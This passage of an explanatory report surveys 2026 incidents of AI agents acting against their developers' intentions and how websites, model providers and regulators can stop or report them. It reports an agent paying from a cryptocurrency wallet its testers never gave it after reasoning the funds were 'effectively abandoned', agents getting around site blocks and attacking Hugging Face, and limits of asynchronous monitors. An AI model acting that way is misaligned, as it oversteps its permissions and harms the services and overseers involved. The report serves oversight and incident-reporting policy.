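In another case, an agent made a payment that no company was in a position to refuse. On June 26, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used it to pay. Forlini reports that the model questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned" because the wallet's details were public. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

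A bank can decline a card payment that looks unusual, but an agent overseen through card networks may have another way to pay, such as cryptocurrency. Most cryptocurrency networks carry out any payment made with the right key, and nobody can reverse it afterwards.

The table compares the five main cases.

| Case | Who acted or noticed first | What the service could see | Whether it acted in time | Whether the agent got around a refusal |
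|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Apparently nothing until OpenAI's email | No | It met no refusal there |
| Government statistics site | The site, which blocked a request | At least one forbidden request | No, because the block failed | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | The agent's actions, but not its operator | Only after it had lost some data | Apparently not |
| German wiki | The wiki's administrator | The pages the agents wrote | Partly | Yes, for a time |
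| Cryptocurrency wallet | OpenAI | No company had to approve the payment | No | It met no refusal |

Hugging Face has a security team and its own AI tools for detecting intruders. Its success is weak evidence of what most sites could do, since a volunteer who runs a wiki has neither.

These cases also include no public package registry or payment company that stopped an agent. This may still happen unnoticed, because banks often can't tell which of the payments they decline came from agents.

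### Limiting everyone's access

In October 2026, several large websites protected themselves by restricting access rather than by trying to recognise agents. Security researchers had used AI to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before sites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Information Age reports that several Australian government websites also went offline for urgent repairs.

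These sites met the condition on timing, unlike most of the services in OpenAI's cases. Their owners knew about the danger in advance and didn't have to identify an attacker. But the sites also shut out ordinary visitors, which a site can justify for a few hours or days but not as a permanent way to deal with agents.

It is hard to know how much harm the limits prevented. SC Media UK reported on October 26 that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers but that there had been no mass attacks. The limits may have helped, or most sites may have installed the fixes in time.

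### What a model provider can stop

A website can only refuse an agent's requests to that site. If the agent depends on a model that a company runs, the company can stop the agent everywhere by refusing to run the model for it.

The provider can do this by stopping a single conversation, suspending one customer's account or withdrawing a model from everyone. OpenAI offers developers a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. The monitor also works asynchronously, so an agent may finish a harmful action before it reacts.

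On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Suppose an agent running on one of those models was working through 1,000 online shops. Without the provider's help, each shop would have had to recognise the agent and block it. Once the model is unavailable, the agent can't decide what to do next and stops at all 1,000, including shops that couldn't have told it from a customer because it was working in the customer's own browser.

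Withdrawing a model is also much less precise than blocking an agent, because it stops an agent helping someone file a tax return as well as one attacking a hospital. Customers who had done nothing wrong couldn't use the two models for 19 days. Suspending one account would be fairer, but the provider would first have to know which account was causing harm.

Operators can also switch to another company's model. OpenAI's agent breached the Medicare portal a week after Anthropic's models became unavailable, and an order to Anthropic couldn't have stopped that. A ban on offering a model to customers wouldn't necessarily stop its developer from testing it internally, and the Medicare and Hugging Face agents were both running internally. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself stopped the tests and quarantined the main model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

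### Why downloadable models escape

Quarantine works only while the developer has the sole copy of the weights. After publishing them, the developer can take down the original files but can't recall downloaded copies, and has no account to suspend.

When responding to the attack, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on Hugging Face's own machines.

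The filters were wrong in this case, and it helped that no provider could block the work. But a criminal running the same model has the same freedom. When Hugging Face published its statement, it didn't know whether the intruder was using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model with none. If it was an open-weight model, no provider could have shut it down or searched its own records for the unidentified operator.

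Someone would still have had to supply the computers. A cloud company can suspend a customer who uses rented machines for an attack, if it learns of the attack, but it can't stop attackers who own their machines. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its agents soon, so providers may be able to stop a smaller share of dangerous agents by withdrawing access in future.

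### Who has to tell whom

OpenAI treated the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed its role a day after making the connection. It treated the messages on the German wiki as another example of misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. SiliconANGLE reports that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting such cases. The classification mattered to the people affected because only the security incident had an established disclosure process.

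OpenAI later wrote that it was "past time" to define when and how to share these incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six reports that the company published in September under its own new framework. This is an improvement, but OpenAI still decides which incidents count and can change the framework later.

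Existing legal duties cover only some of these cases. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that loses control of personal data normally has 72 hours after discovering the breach to tell the regulator. This duty wouldn't apply to a case like the Medicare breach if the agent reached no personal information. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. It defines these by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so pages of messages on a wiki wouldn't normally qualify.

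Australia plans to go further. PM&C's review recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines, including for misaligned behaviour. On November 10, the government announced plans for a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that don't "rapidly" notify it of cybersecurity incidents. The government is also considering a criminal offence that would apply when a company's model causes harm and the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The legislation is due in 2027.

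A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within three days of recording it, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, almost four weeks sooner than it did. But that would still have been up to 57 days after the breach. To shorten the remaining delay, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents as they work, or at least to review their records promptly.

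It also matters who receives the report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists this as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system, along with which events to report, how to enforce reporting and what happens afterwards. A report to a government can help it spot patterns across companies. The wiki's administrator also needs to know what happened, but wouldn't learn it from a report to a regulator unless the regulator passed it on.

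Services could also usefully send reports to operators. The statistics site's block might have warned OpenAI early if the site had been able to report it to the right team. Sites refuse far too many bots to report every refusal, but they could report a client that kept trying to get past a block. To do that, a site would need to know who the operator was, which is a practical argument for identification even where the site doesn't want to admit agents.

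### What the record leaves out

Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies whose agents caused the harm. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the AI evaluation group METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A developer that never looks for incidents, or never publishes them, would have none on the list, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often.

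A few cases come from independent testers. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a cybersecurity challenge. According to Scientific American, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. The institute was testing the agents itself, so this report also comes from people who could watch the agents rather than from a website they visited.

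The cases may also exaggerate the danger from agents that ordinary customers use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working with reduced safeguards on extremely difficult tasks. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some conditions. On the other hand, OpenAI could search its own records of billions of runs, but nobody can do this for agents that run privately on open-weight models.

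More cases are likely to emerge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that the company would disclose further incidents but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Yet OpenAI marked two of the four cases published the following week as "critical".

Attempts that services blocked are the largest gap in the public record. The public learned that the Australian health institute had kept an agent out only because the same agent then broke into the Medicare portal. If the agent had given up after the first attempt, there might have been no investigation or record of it. Wei and Heim's definition of an incident includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. If services and operators reported those events too, researchers could begin to compare the attempts that services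 stopped with the ones they missed.
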